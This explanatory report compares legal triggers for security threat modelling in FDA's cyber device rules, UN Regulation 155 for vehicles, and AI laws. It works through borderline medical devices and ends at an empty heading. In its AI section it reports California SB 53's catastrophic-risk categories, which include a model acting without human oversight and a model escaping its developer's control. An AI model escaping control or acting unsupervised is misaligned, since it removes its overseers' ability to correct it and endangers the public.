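# Which products must have a security threat model: FDA's cyber device definition, UN Regulation 155, and the thresholds used for AI models

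## What a trigger is and what it switches on

Product safety law deals mostly with accidents, such as a battery overheating or a brake wearing out. Over the past several years, legislators and regulators have added rules that require manufacturers of certain products to work out how someone could interfere with those products through their software or connections, and to show an authority what they have done about the risk. Each rule has a test for which products it covers, and the tests differ a good deal between industries.

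A threat model is a structured account of who or what could attack a system, by which routes, and with what harm. The duty to document one is more explicit for a goods trailer with a small computer controlling its brakes than for an insulin pump that accepts instructions from a phone over Bluetooth, even though a forged instruction could put a dangerous dose of insulin into the pump's wearer. Under UN Regulation No. 155, an international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, the approval authority must refuse the trailer's design if the manufacturer has not assessed the risks from a fixed list of threats. The pump's manufacturer must satisfy section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is demanding in other ways but does not mention threat models. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, only recommends one.

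A threat model for the pump might include a person within radio range who sends a false dose command and someone who tampers with the server that supplies the pump's software updates. For each threat, it would record the harm to the patient and the measure that guards against it. FDA's guidance to manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), describes a roughly similar order, in which manufacturers find the security objectives, risks and vulnerabilities across the whole system and then define countermeasures. A good model also states its assumptions. For example, FDA advises manufacturers to assume that a hospital network is hostile, with an adversary on it who can alter, drop and replay messages.

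### The four parts of a trigger

An applicability trigger is the legal test for whether a duty applies to a product, company or event. It has four parts: the object tested, the property it must have, the event that activates the duty, and the exceptions.

The object is what the law classifies as covered or not covered. Under Section 524B, it is a medical device. Under Regulation 155, it is a vehicle type, meaning a design rather than an individual vehicle. Two trailers belong to the same type if they share the manufacturer's designation and do not differ in the essentials of their electronics and external interfaces. The object can also be a company, as in the California AI law described below, where the heavier duties depend partly on the developer's revenue.

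The property is what the object must have or be. The trailer must belong to a listed vehicle category and have at least one electronic control unit (ECU), a small computer that controls a function such as braking. An engineer can check this from a parts list. The pump must meet the statutory definition of a "cyber device", which requires software, the ability to connect to the internet, and characteristics that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Deciding whether a characteristic could be vulnerable takes more judgement than counting control units.

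A product with the property is subject to the duty only after a triggering event. For the pump, that event is a premarket submission, the application a manufacturer files with FDA before selling a device or a significantly changed version of it. The manufacturer of a pump that went on sale in 2019 owes nothing under section 524B until it files a new submission, even if the pump has the same software and Bluetooth radio as one FDA is reviewing today. For the trailer, the event is an application for type approval, an authority's certification of a vehicle design.

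Exceptions exclude products that would otherwise meet a trigger. Section 524B lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services exempt devices, or categories of devices, by publishing a list in the Federal Register. Regulation 155 has no such list in its scope clause, though it sets less strict requirements for some older vehicle types.

### Medical devices: a duty to be secure, with the threat model as evidence

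Congress added section 524B in December 2022. The section, now in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, imposes three duties on anyone who files a submission for a cyber device.

The manufacturer must give FDA a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities once the device is on the market. The plan must include procedures for coordinated disclosure, in which outside researchers report a flaw and the manufacturer makes it public in an orderly way. The manufacturer must also design and maintain processes that provide "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". It must patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that it has to justify, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that cycle. It must supply a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components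 in the device.

Threat models fall under the middle duty, which calls for a "reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity. Congress did not define that phrase, so a manufacturer has to persuade FDA with evidence, and the agency's guidance describes the evidence it would like to see. FDA wants threat modelling throughout the design process that covers every element of the system, with the documentation and a reason for the choice of method included in the submission. It also wants the manufacturer to be able to trace each item from the threat model through the risk assessment to the tests. In the guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement, and manufacturers may use any other approach that satisfies the statute.

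The distinction probably matters less than it seems for a manufacturer that wants its device on the market. FDA gives the example of alarm software for a central nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. The agency may ask for more data, and if the answer is inadequate, it would likely find the software not substantially equivalent to the product already on sale, which blocks the usual route to market. Although the fault in that example is missing encryption rather than a missing threat model, a manufacturer that has never modelled its threats will struggle to answer FDA's request. Failure to meet the "reasonable assurance" duty is also a prohibited act under the statute, whatever the outcome of the submission.

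FDA recommends but does not require threat modelling. The recommendation covers any device with cybersecurity considerations, including devices without a network connection and devices that need no premarket submission, while the law's binding duties apply only to cyber devices in a submission. Section 524B lets FDA add requirements by regulation, and a rule making threat models compulsory for cyber devices would seem to fit within that power.

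### Vehicles: a compulsory risk assessment

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is more direct. Paragraph 7.3.3 requires the manufacturer to identify the critical elements of the vehicle type and perform "an exhaustive risk assessment" that covers the individual elements and their interactions with each other and with systems outside the vehicle.

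The risk assessment that the Regulation requires has much the same content as a threat model, covering attackers, their routes and the harms they could cause. Part A of Annex 5 lists threats with examples of how an attacker might carry them out. One group concerns the servers that manufacturers use to communicate with vehicles on the road. An employee might abuse access rights, an outsider might break in over the internet or plug in a USB stick, or an attack might stop the server working and so disrupt the vehicles that depend on it. The annex also includes possible impacts for manufacturers to consider, from an effect on safe driving to a loss of data. The manufacturer must consider every threat in Part A and any other relevant risk, whereas FDA leaves the manufacturer to draw up its own list.

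The trailer's manufacturer would therefore have to work through Annex 5 even if many entries had little bearing on a vehicle with one control unit and few connections. It could record that a threat poses no real risk to this design, but it could not leave the threat out. Under paragraph 5.1.3, the authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer did not perform the assessment, expressly including when it did not consider all the Annex 5 threats.

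Once triggered, the regulation also requires the manufacturer to protect the design against the risks it found and test those protections before approval. The authority, or a technical service working for it, then checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rated high, so a poor assessment could also misdirect the testing. The manufacturer must have a cybersecurity management system, meaning company-wide processes for handling these risks during development, production and the years when the vehicles are on the road. The authority certifies that system for at most three years at a time, and the manufacturer must report on its monitoring at least once a year. These requirements apply even to a company that builds a single type of trailer with electronic brakes.

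### AI models: the product as a source of harm

The laws for AI models use the same mechanism for a rather different purpose. A threat model for a pump or a trailer treats the product as the target, whereas AI laws treat it mainly as a possible source of harm, either because a person misuses it or because it acts in ways its developer did not intend. AI developers use "threat model" in this wider sense, to mean an account of how a model could contribute to serious harm.

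The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI models on providers of those with systemic risk, a class for the most capable models, identified partly by the amount of computation used in training. Providers must notify the European Commission and, under Article 55, assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a law firm's chart of the Act, also lists adequate cybersecurity and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. Placing a model on the EU market triggers the duties, which apply from 2 August 2025 according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Models in research, development or prototyping before that point are exempt, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, an explainer from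 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The EU has since amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards were late for high-risk AI systems, a separate class from general-purpose models.

California's counterpart is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) fairly describes its duties as disclosure, reporting and transparency. The statute, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not prescribe a particular risk assessment. A "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, must write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the company decides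 whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it acts on that decision. When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the assessments it made under the framework. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

The developer chooses its own method, but the statute defines the harms. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from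 its developer's or user's control. This definition already outlines a threat model, with far fewer entries than the vehicle annex and much larger harms. The framework must also cover older kinds of threat, because it has to address the protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against tampering and theft.

### Two ways for a trigger to miss

Each of these tests uses something a regulator can check as a proxy for the risk the law is meant to address. The two do not always match, so a trigger can be over-inclusive, covering products that do not pose the risk, or under-inclusive, missing products that do.

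Suppose a law required a threat model only for medical thermometers that can connect to a network. It would cover a home thermometer that only sends readings to a phone, but not an unconnected thermometer that controls an incubator's heating, even though anyone able to reach that device could falsify the temperature and harm the infant inside. Covering the home thermometer seems unnecessary if the law aims to protect only the one patient, but it may be justified if the law aims to protect the whole network. FDA points out that an attacker may use a low-risk device as a way into others nearby.

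Legislators sometimes knowingly accept that a trigger will miss some cases. In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also said that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed.

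## The three criteria of the cyber device definition

Section 524B(c) defines a cyber device as one that meets three criteria. It must include software "validated, installed, or authorized by the sponsor", have "the ability to connect to the internet", and contain technological characteristics "that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats". The sponsor is whoever files the premarket submission, normally the manufacturer. FDA reads the internet criterion so broadly that few devices with software fall outside the definition.

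### From "or" to "and"

The definition began in March 2022 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting and Transforming Cyber Health Care Act of 2022* (2022), known as the PATCH Act, and changed at each step on the way to becoming law. Senators Bill Cassidy and Tammy Baldwin introduced the U.S. Senate's *PATCH Act* (2022) about two weeks after the House version. In June the House passed a larger FDA bill with a reworked definition, and in December Congress enacted section 524B as part of the omnibus spending law for 2023.

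| Text | Software | Internet | Vulnerability | A device needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Senate bill, March 2022 | "includes software" | "is intended to connect" | No such criterion | Either one |
| U.S. House of Representatives bill, June 2022 | Includes software, as or in a device | "has the ability to connect" | Characteristics that could be vulnerable | Any one |
| Section 524B in the U.S. Code, December 2022 | Software that the sponsor validated, installed or authorised | "has the ability to connect" | Characteristics that the sponsor validated, installed or authorised and that could be vulnerable | All three |

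Replacing "is intended to connect" with "has the ability to connect" supports FDA's broader reading of the final text, because the test now depends on what the device can do rather than what the manufacturer plans. Replacing "or" with "and" supports a narrower reading. Under the House bill, a device with software was a cyber device whether or not it could connect to anything, so the breadth of the internet criterion hardly mattered. Once Congress required all three criteria, the internet criterion could exclude some devices with software. If nearly every device with software can connect, replacing "or" with "and" achieved very little.

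### Software that the sponsor put there

Software counts if the sponsor has done any one of the three things in the phrase "validated, installed, or authorized", even if someone else wrote it. A commercial operating system inside an infusion pump counts because the manufacturer installed it. A program that a hospital adds without the manufacturer's approval does not count, but this rarely changes whether the device meets the criterion, because a device that can run the hospital's program almost always has software from its manufacturer too. The phrase "as a device or in a device" covers both standalone programs, such as one that analyses scans on an ordinary computer, and code built into equipment.

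FDA also counts firmware (the low-level software stored in a device's hardware) and programmable logic as software. In a footnote, it justifies including programmable logic by citing definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST describes a programmable logic controller as a solid-state control system with a memory that users can program for functions such as timing, counting and arithmetic. FDA distinguishes the hardware controller from the programmable logic that instructs it. Because NIST's definitions of software include programs and data stored in hardware, FDA concludes that programmable logic is a type of software.

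The conclusion seems right, but the argument for it is odd, since programmable logic controllers are mostly factory equipment. A medical device is more likely to contain a programmable chip such as a field-programmable gate array, which the manufacturer configures by loading a file that determines how the chip's circuits connect. NIST's "data stored in hardware" is broad enough to include this file, although a manufacturer might argue that the file describes hardware because the chip need not run instructions one after another. Including it also makes practical sense, because anyone who can replace the file can change what the device does. A device with fixed circuits and no stored program remains outside the definition.

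### The ability to connect to the internet

FDA considers that a device meets this criterion if it can connect "whether intentionally or unintentionally", through any means, including at any point the manufacturer identifies when it evaluates the device's threat surface and environment of use. *Select Updates for the Premarket Cybersecurity Guidance* (2024), the draft version of this interpretation, adapts a NIST definition of the threat surface as the points where a threat can try to enter a system, affect it or extract data from it. FDA prefers "threat surface" to the more common "attack surface" because a threat can endanger a device without being an attack.

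A manufacturer therefore has to do some of the security analysis the law is meant to trigger before it knows whether the law applies. For example, if an insulin pump communicates only with a handheld controller, its manufacturer also has to check what the controller communicates with, because a controller that synchronises with a phone gives the pump a route to the internet. In FDA's *Draft Guidance* (2024), a webinar on the proposal, Matthew Hazelett, a cybersecurity policy analyst at the agency, described this as taking "a larger system view".

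FDA names features that it treats as sufficient, and adds that the list is not exhaustive:

- connections to a network, a server or a cloud provider;
- radio communication, including Wi-Fi, cellular and Bluetooth;
- magnetic induction;
- hardware connectors "capable of connecting to the internet", with USB, ethernet and serial ports as the examples.

Some of these are not what people ordinarily think of as internet connections. With magnetic induction, a coil in an external programmer varies a magnetic field, which induces a data-carrying current in a coil inside an implant. The implant never contacts a website, but the programmer may well receive its software from an online server, and FDA uses that arrangement elsewhere in its guidance as an example of an update path that needs end-to-end protection. According to a footnote to the entry for connectors, a device has the ability to connect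 if a technician needs to plug into its USB port to service it, even briefly.

FDA ignores the sponsor's intentions because, in its view, it is "well-demonstrated" that a device able to connect can end up connected even if the sponsor didn't intend it. As evidence, FDA cites reports on WannaCry, ransomware that spread between Windows computers across networks in May 2017, encrypted their files and demanded payment. WannaCry also infected medical devices in hospitals.

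WannaCry spread automatically to whatever vulnerable machines it could reach, which is good evidence that a manufacturer's plans are a poor guide to a device's exposure. It is much weaker evidence for FDA's list of features that count as the ability to connect. The machines it encrypted ran Windows and were reachable over a network, so we can infer little from them about an implant with an induction coil or a monitor with a serial port. FDA's sentence is also about devices that can already connect, and the dispute is over whether a serial port gives a device that ability. FDA includes serial ports in its list without giving an argument.

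### Characteristics that could be vulnerable

FDA quotes the vulnerability criterion in its guidance but does not interpret it. The criterion refers to "any such technological characteristics", yet the definition mentions no technological characteristics before that point. "Such" probably refers to the software and the internet connection. In the same Act's rules for comparing a new device with one already on sale, technological characteristics include a device's materials, design, energy source and other features, which would cover software.

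It is hard to think of a device that has the sponsor's software and can connect to the internet but fails this criterion. Even if a sensor only transmits and cannot receive commands, someone could intercept its readings, or imitate its signal to send false readings to the receiving system.

A manufacturer would have difficulty arguing that strong encryption and thorough testing take a device out of the definition, because the word "could" refers to possibility, not likelihood. Excluding well-secured devices would also defeat the purpose of the section, since their manufacturers would no longer have to patch them and the devices would stay secure only until someone found a flaw.

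Even a device that reaches the internet only through an adapter that a hospital attached on its own initiative meets the third criterion. A flaw in the adapter does not count, because the criterion covers only characteristics that the sponsor validated, installed or authorised. But data arriving through the adapter ends up in the sponsor's software, which could have flaws of its own.

So the criterion appears to exclude almost no device that meets the other two. The House bill may explain why. In that bill, the same words followed an "or", so they could bring in a device that had a weakness but neither software nor an internet connection. Congress changed the "or" to "and", which made the words an additional requirement instead of another way to qualify.

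A manufacturer could object that, because courts generally try to give effect to every part of a statute, the criterion must require more than a theoretical weakness, perhaps one that a threat could realistically reach and exploit. The phrase "could be vulnerable" gives that argument little support. But FDA has not offered a competing interpretation, so a court would start from the text alone.

### How FDA arrived at its reading

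FDA published its main premarket cybersecurity guidance in September 2023, nine months after Congress passed section 524B, but the guidance did not explain the definition. According to Hazelett, this was because the law came too late in the process of finishing the document. DiAngelo (2024) pointed out in *FDA drafts ‘select updates’ to guidance on medical device cybersecurity* that the guidance also had a wider scope than the statute.

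The interpretation first appeared in the draft of 13 March 2024, almost a year after the law took effect. FDA made it final in June 2025, as a new section of the main guidance. In February 2026, FDA reissued the whole document to match its new quality management rules for manufacturers, which had taken effect the day before. The reissue kept the list of connecting features that RAPS's *FDA replaces cybersecurity guidance for medical devices, again* (2025) quoted from the June 2025 version.

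FDA kept most of the draft, including the passage about intentional and unintentional connections, which is unchanged. It shortened the draft's list from six entries to four by moving Wi-Fi, cellular and Bluetooth under radio communication, which was already on the list. It also changed "inductive communications" to "magnetic inductive communications". The current text adds footnotes on induction and USB servicing, and it introduces the definition by stating that a device must meet "all of the following criteria", where the draft only quoted the statute.

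FDA also changed its evidence. The draft cited a report on MedJack, a name for attacks that use medical devices as a foothold in hospital networks, and a news article on WannaCry. The current version relies on WannaCry alone and cites a federal security alert about it. This slightly weakens FDA's case, because the MedJack attackers deliberately targeted medical devices.

### What manufacturers asked for

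FDA took comments on the draft until 13 May 2024. Hayes (2024), in *Stakeholders request tweaks to FDA's device cybersecurity guidance*, reported two sets of objections to the internet criterion, which are less similar than they first appear.

Iradimed, which makes infusion pumps and patient monitors for use around MRI scanners, called FDA's reading overly broad. The company argued that any radio feature or data port would count, even on a device that could not connect to the internet without "a third party attachment". It wanted FDA to limit the criterion to devices that have built-in internet capability and are intentionally connected to the internet.

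The proposal's limit to intentional connections would bring back roughly the Senate's wording, which Congress had dropped. Its point about attachments is stronger. A desk lamp does not have the ability to connect to the internet merely because someone sells a smart plug. But a computer with an ethernet port does have that ability, even though it needs a cable, a router and a service provider, so needing outside equipment can't be the test. A better test might be whether the device's own software can exchange data through the port with whatever is on the other end. That would include most service ports and exclude a socket that only charges a battery. FDA's phrase "capable of connecting to the internet" is compatible with this distinction, but FDA does not draw it.

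The trade association AdvaMed mainly wanted FDA to clarify its terms. It asked FDA to change its wording on "internet". Its explanation is awkwardly phrased, but it seems to have wanted the word to include any connection to any untrusted network. It reasoned that Bluetooth Low Energy devices have no internet address, but that an attacker could use Bluetooth to reach them from a device that does. FDA's list would make more sense under this definition. AdvaMed also suggested a definition of "network-connectable" from the safety standards body UL, which covers anything that can connect, by wire or wirelessly, to another device, component or piece of software.

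Neither suggestion would have excluded many devices. The UL definition is if anything broader than FDA's reading, since two instruments joined by a cable would satisfy it without an internet connection, which would be hard to reconcile with a statute that uses the word "internet". AdvaMed was more interested in matching the amount of paperwork to the risk. For example, a manufacturer that had physically disabled every port on a device could state this and submit less documentation, but AdvaMed thought it should not use the definition to avoid considering cybersecurity at all.

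FDA did not answer the comments one by one in its notice announcing the final guidance. It wrote that it had revised the draft "as appropriate", including by adding examples to clarify new terms. In the guidance itself, FDA adopted neither AdvaMed's meaning of "internet" nor the UL definition, and it kept the ports that Iradimed had objected to. Under the footnote on USB servicing, even a port used only for occasional maintenance is enough to meet the internet criterion, which directly contradicts Iradimed's position. AdvaMed had also complained that "unacceptable vulnerability", a term in the patching duty, had no standard definition, and the final version explains the term at some length.

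Some criticism continued after June 2025. In *FDA retains non-statutory definition of cyber device in final guidance*, McCarty (2025) objected that FDA applies its guidance to any device with software, although the statute seems to exempt software without connectivity. This is true of the guidance as a whole, but FDA's cyber device definition still requires the ability to connect. A stronger objection is that this requirement excludes so little. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *FDA finalizes cyber device “select updates” guidance*, FDA will probably treat a device as a cyber device in practice if its software can receive an update, whether through the device itself or through its environment of use.

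### What force the reading has

FDA's guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may take another approach. That freedom makes sense for methods such as threat modelling but less sense for a definition. A device either meets the definition of a cyber device or does not, so a manufacturer that disagrees with FDA on this has no alternative approach to propose.

FDA's reading has practical force mainly because of the review process. Most manufacturers file a 510(k), the submission that compares a new device with one already on sale, and they generally must use an electronic template called eSTAR. According to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the agency puts an eSTAR submission on hold if the cybersecurity section lacks accurate responses and the relevant attachments. A manufacturer that relies on its own narrower reading therefore risks a delay before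 substantive review begins. FDA invites manufacturers who are unsure about their device to contact the agency, which will presumably apply its own interpretation. For most companies, preparing the documents is likely to be cheaper than a dispute that keeps the product off the market.

In court, however, FDA could not enforce the guidance itself and would have to show that the device meets the statutory definition. Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means.

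*Loper Bright* has little effect on the weight courts give FDA's guidance, because non-binding guidance rarely qualified for *Chevron* deference. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), courts gave it only as much weight as its reasoning deserved, and they can still do that. The decision matters more for formal regulations. Before 2024, FDA could have put its definition into a regulation and expected a court to accept any reasonable version. Now a judge would look for the best reading of the statute even if FDA issued a regulation, unless Congress had delegated the question to the agency. Section 524B lets FDA add requirements and exempt devices, but it does not expressly delegate the meaning of "cyber device".

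Under *Skidmore*, a court considers how thorough and well reasoned an interpretation is and whether the agency has kept to it. FDA has been consistent, using the same core wording since March 2024, and it knows a lot about how hospitals connect equipment, but its reasoning is thin. In the guidance, FDA does not discuss why Congress changed "or" to "and", what the vulnerability criterion adds, or why a port that needs an adapter counts as an ability of the device. FDA finished the text a year after *Loper Bright* but did not add an argument from the statute's wording.

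Some items on the list would probably be easier to defend in court than others. Wi-Fi, cellular and ethernet connections easily fit the statute's words. Bluetooth and induction depend on FDA's view that a device can connect through another device, which is plausible given the word "ability". A bare serial port on a device that never joins a network would be the hardest to defend. If the dispute were about a fact, such as whether a particular port can carry data to and from a network, courts would still give considerable weight to FDA's technical findings.

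Winning such a case would free the manufacturer from the three cyber device duties, but it might not gain much. Congress provided, in a note printed with section 524B in the U.S. Code, that the section does not affect FDA's existing authority to ensure that devices are safe and effective. FDA believes cybersecurity can be part of that judgement, so it could still ask the manufacturer how it had protected the port.

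## Borderline devices worked through the test

The three criteria in section 524B(c) apply only to medical devices. Hazelett told a participant at FDA's April 2024 webinar that the cyber device definition does not change the definition of a medical device. Whether a product is a medical device and whether it can connect to the internet decide almost every borderline case, because disputed products nearly always contain software and the vulnerability criterion excludes almost none of them.

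FDA's published answers vary in authority. Some are in its guidance, and staff gave others at two webinars, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023) and one in April 2024. Under FDA's regulations, an employee's spoken answer is informal and does not commit the agency. The moderator warned that staff might not be able to discuss a specific device, so most of the webinar answers concern a type of product. Both webinars took place before FDA finalised its interpretation.

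On FDA's reading, eight borderline products come out as follows.

| Product | Cyber device? | Deciding question | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device data system that is not itself a device | No | Is it a device? | FDA staff, 2023, and FDA staff, 2024 |
| Diagnostic software on the customer's PC | Almost always | Internet | FDA staff, 2024 |
| Software accessory that reaches the internet only through another device | Probably | Internet | Inference; staff discussed only the documentation |
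| Implant that communicates with its programmer by magnetic induction | Yes | Internet | FDA guidance |
| Ventilator with a USB port used only for servicing | Yes | Internet | FDA guidance, which describes a device serviced by USB |
| Device with a serial port and no network function | Probably | Internet | Inference from the list in FDA's guidance |
| Standalone device with software and no connections | No | Internet | The statute, and FDA staff indirectly, 2024 |
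| Device whose ports the manufacturer disabled | Probably not, if the change is permanent | Internet | Inference; no official answer |

### Products that may not be devices

A medical device data system transfers, stores or displays data from medical devices without controlling them. A hospital might use one to copy readings from bedside monitors into patients' records. In November 2023, a participant asked FDA staff whether a manufacturer must supply a software bill of materials for a data system that is part of its product but is not legally a device. Hazelett said it need not, but must consider how the data system could affect the security of the device in the submission. In April 2024 he described data systems as "related systems", which the statute requires manufacturers to keep secure along with the device.

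FDA explains in a footnote to the guidance that it evaluates related systems only as far as needed to determine that the device stays secure when it interacts with them. The threat model for a bedside monitor should therefore cover an attacker who reaches the monitor through the data system, but probably not one who reads the stored records without affecting the monitor.

In April 2024, a participant asked about both data systems that are devices and those that are not, and Hazelett gave the same answer for both. That answer seems incomplete, because a data system that is legally a device, runs its manufacturer's software and connects to a hospital network would meet all three criteria.

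FDA can also change its view of whether a product is a device even if the product hasn't changed. In mid-2025, the agency said in a warning letter and then a safety communication that products estimating blood pressure are medical devices, because blood pressure is inherently linked to conditions such as hypertension. On 6 January 2026, it revised its 2019 guidance on general wellness products. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a non-invasive product that estimates blood pressure can now qualify as a wellness product.

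Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) lists some of the conditions: the readings must serve only wellness purposes, and the product must not pose a safety risk or replace a device that FDA has authorised. The product must also avoid clinical claims, thresholds and prompts for medical management, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. The manufacturer's marketing can therefore determine whether a product qualifies. FDA wrote, in a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices*, that a blood pressure product would lose its low-risk wellness status if claims about it implied medical or clinical use.

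Suppose a wristband estimates blood pressure and sends the readings to a phone over Bluetooth. It has software and, on FDA's reading, the ability to connect to the internet, so whether it is a cyber device depends on whether it is a device. The new policy does not fully answer that. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* distinguishes between software functions that are exempt from the device definition and low-risk devices for which FDA uses enforcement discretion, meaning it chooses not to enforce rules that still apply. An exempt function cannot be a cyber device. A wristband under enforcement discretion may still legally be one, but its manufacturer does not have to file the premarket submission that would trigger the cybersecurity duties. If FDA returned to its 2025 position, the manufacturer would probably have to file, and would then owe a vulnerability plan and a software bill of materials.

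FDA seems to have had injury rather than attacks in mind when it judged these products to be low-risk. In the passage RAPS quotes, the agency reasons that the monitoring technology does not endanger users or other people even without regulatory controls. That reasoning has little bearing on whether someone could use a patient's wristband to reach other hospital equipment. Elsewhere, FDA gives that possibility as its reason for taking low-risk devices seriously.

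Some software for doctors is also outside the definition of a device. Congress excluded certain clinical decision support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

- it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system;
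- it displays, analyses or prints medical information;
- it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

On the same day in January 2026, FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions. The new guidance omits a discussion of how automated the software is and how urgent the doctor's decision is. Both factors could previously count against a program, so their removal may take some programs out of the device definition, and therefore out of section 524B. FDA also announced enforcement discretion for a program that offers only one recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate. Such a program may still be a device, as JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* notes. FDA does not define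 "clinically appropriate", so the manufacturer has to judge what it means, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

FDA issued both revisions without seeking public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual because the changes to policy and statutory interpretation were more than minor.

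Of two programs on the same hospital computer, one can therefore be a device and the other not. A program that analyses CT scans fails the first condition and remains a device, while one that compares a patient's recorded diagnosis with published treatment guidelines, and shows the doctor which guideline it used, may meet all four. An attacker who gained control of the computer could tamper with either program and mislead the doctor, but section 524B could apply only to the scan program.

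### Software that relies on other equipment

The scan program has no radio or port of its own, so any ability to connect must come from the computer that runs it. In April 2024, a participant asked FDA staff about software that a manufacturer supplies for customers to install on their own PCs. Hazelett replied that most standalone medical software, and "pretty much all that we have considered so far", counted as a cyber device because of its platform, such as a cloud service, phone, tablet or computer.

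FDA has to consider the platform a program runs on to some extent, because the cyber device definition covers standalone programs and a program can't connect without hardware. A manufacturer might object that the statutory test is whether the device can connect, and that the PC isn't part of the device. This objection is strongest for a program with no networking code, such as one that opens a scan from the hard disk, measures a tumour and displays the result.

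Hazelett's "most" allows for exceptions, but he didn't describe any. The best candidate is probably a program that runs only on a dedicated computer with no network connection. But that computer is likely to have a USB port, which FDA would usually count as the ability to connect to the internet.

The manufacturer does not control the customer's PC but can tell the customer how to protect it. FDA suggests that labelling could cover protections such as anti-malware software, a firewall and password requirements. If the manufacturer relies on users to manage a risk, FDA recommends that it consider testing whether they can.

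Another participant in April 2024 asked about a software accessory that he did not consider a cyber device itself, but that connected to the internet indirectly through other medical devices. Hazelett did not say whether he agreed. He said FDA would still look for cybersecurity information about the accessory, including how it could affect the main device and the larger system.

If the accessory is a device, it would probably be a cyber device. FDA counts a connection "through any means", including for an implant whose only link is to an external programmer. Treating an accessory differently because it links to a monitor or a pump would be hard to justify. FDA expects documentation to scale with risk, so it could still accept a shorter submission for an accessory that does little.

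### Coils and ports

An implant that exchanges data with its programmer by magnetic induction is among the clearer cases, because FDA lists magnetic inductive communications under the internet criterion and describes this arrangement in a footnote. The implant also has firmware from the manufacturer, and someone could imitate the programmer's signal. FDA's entry covers only communication, so an implant that uses a coil just to recharge its battery would not meet the internet criterion on that basis.

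Hazelett said in April 2024 that FDA expects faster or more routine updates for cloud software than for an embedded implant. The implant's manufacturer doesn't have to match the update schedule of an online service, even though the implant counts as a cyber device, but it has to justify a timeline that suits the technology and the risk.

The ventilator's status follows from FDA's footnote on servicing, which counts even a brief USB connection. In an FDA webinar in November 2023, before the agency had published its interpretation, Hazelett gave a different reason for concern about USB ports. He said reviewers look at whether someone could plug in a dongle, a small adapter that would add Bluetooth or Wi-Fi.

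The two reasons do not cover all the same devices. A dongle gives the ventilator a connection only if the ventilator's software can operate it, which normally requires a driver, the code that lets a computer use a particular piece of hardware. A ventilator that recognises only the manufacturer's service tool would not work with the dongle, but it would still be a cyber device under the footnote. A practical argument for including it is that a technician's laptop may have been online the day before and could carry malicious software to the ventilator.

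Serial ports, an older type of connector that sends data one bit after another, are a harder case. A laboratory instrument might use one to send results to a printer. FDA's list includes serial ports, but a manufacturer could argue that a port which only sends text to a printer is not "capable of connecting to the internet". One reply, close to Hazelett's reasoning about dongles, is that a hospital could buy a converter that puts the same data on its network. Neither webinar dealt with a device whose only connector is a serial port.

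A participant at the November 2023 webinar asked a similar question, about testing for older devices that do not connect to networks. Hazelett did not say whether those devices are cyber devices. He said that any new submission should include all the recommended testing and documentation, whether or not the product is a cyber device. If a manufacturer follows all of FDA's recommendations, the serial port therefore makes little difference to the documents it prepares, though it does affect which of them the law requires.

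Public records of past decisions may not show how FDA classified a similar product. In December 2025, FDA cleared an image processor for hysteroscopes, the cameras doctors use to look inside the uterus (FDA, 2025). Its listed accessories include a power adapter, a cable to the camera and an optional HDMI cable, which carries video to a screen. In the public 510(k) summary, the manufacturer reports that it evaluated cybersecurity according to FDA's premarket guidance but does not say whether the processor is a cyber device. HDMI is not among FDA's examples of connectors. A competitor with a similar product could not tell from the summary whether the company believed section 524B applied or was following recommendations that cover any device with software.

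### Devices with no working connection

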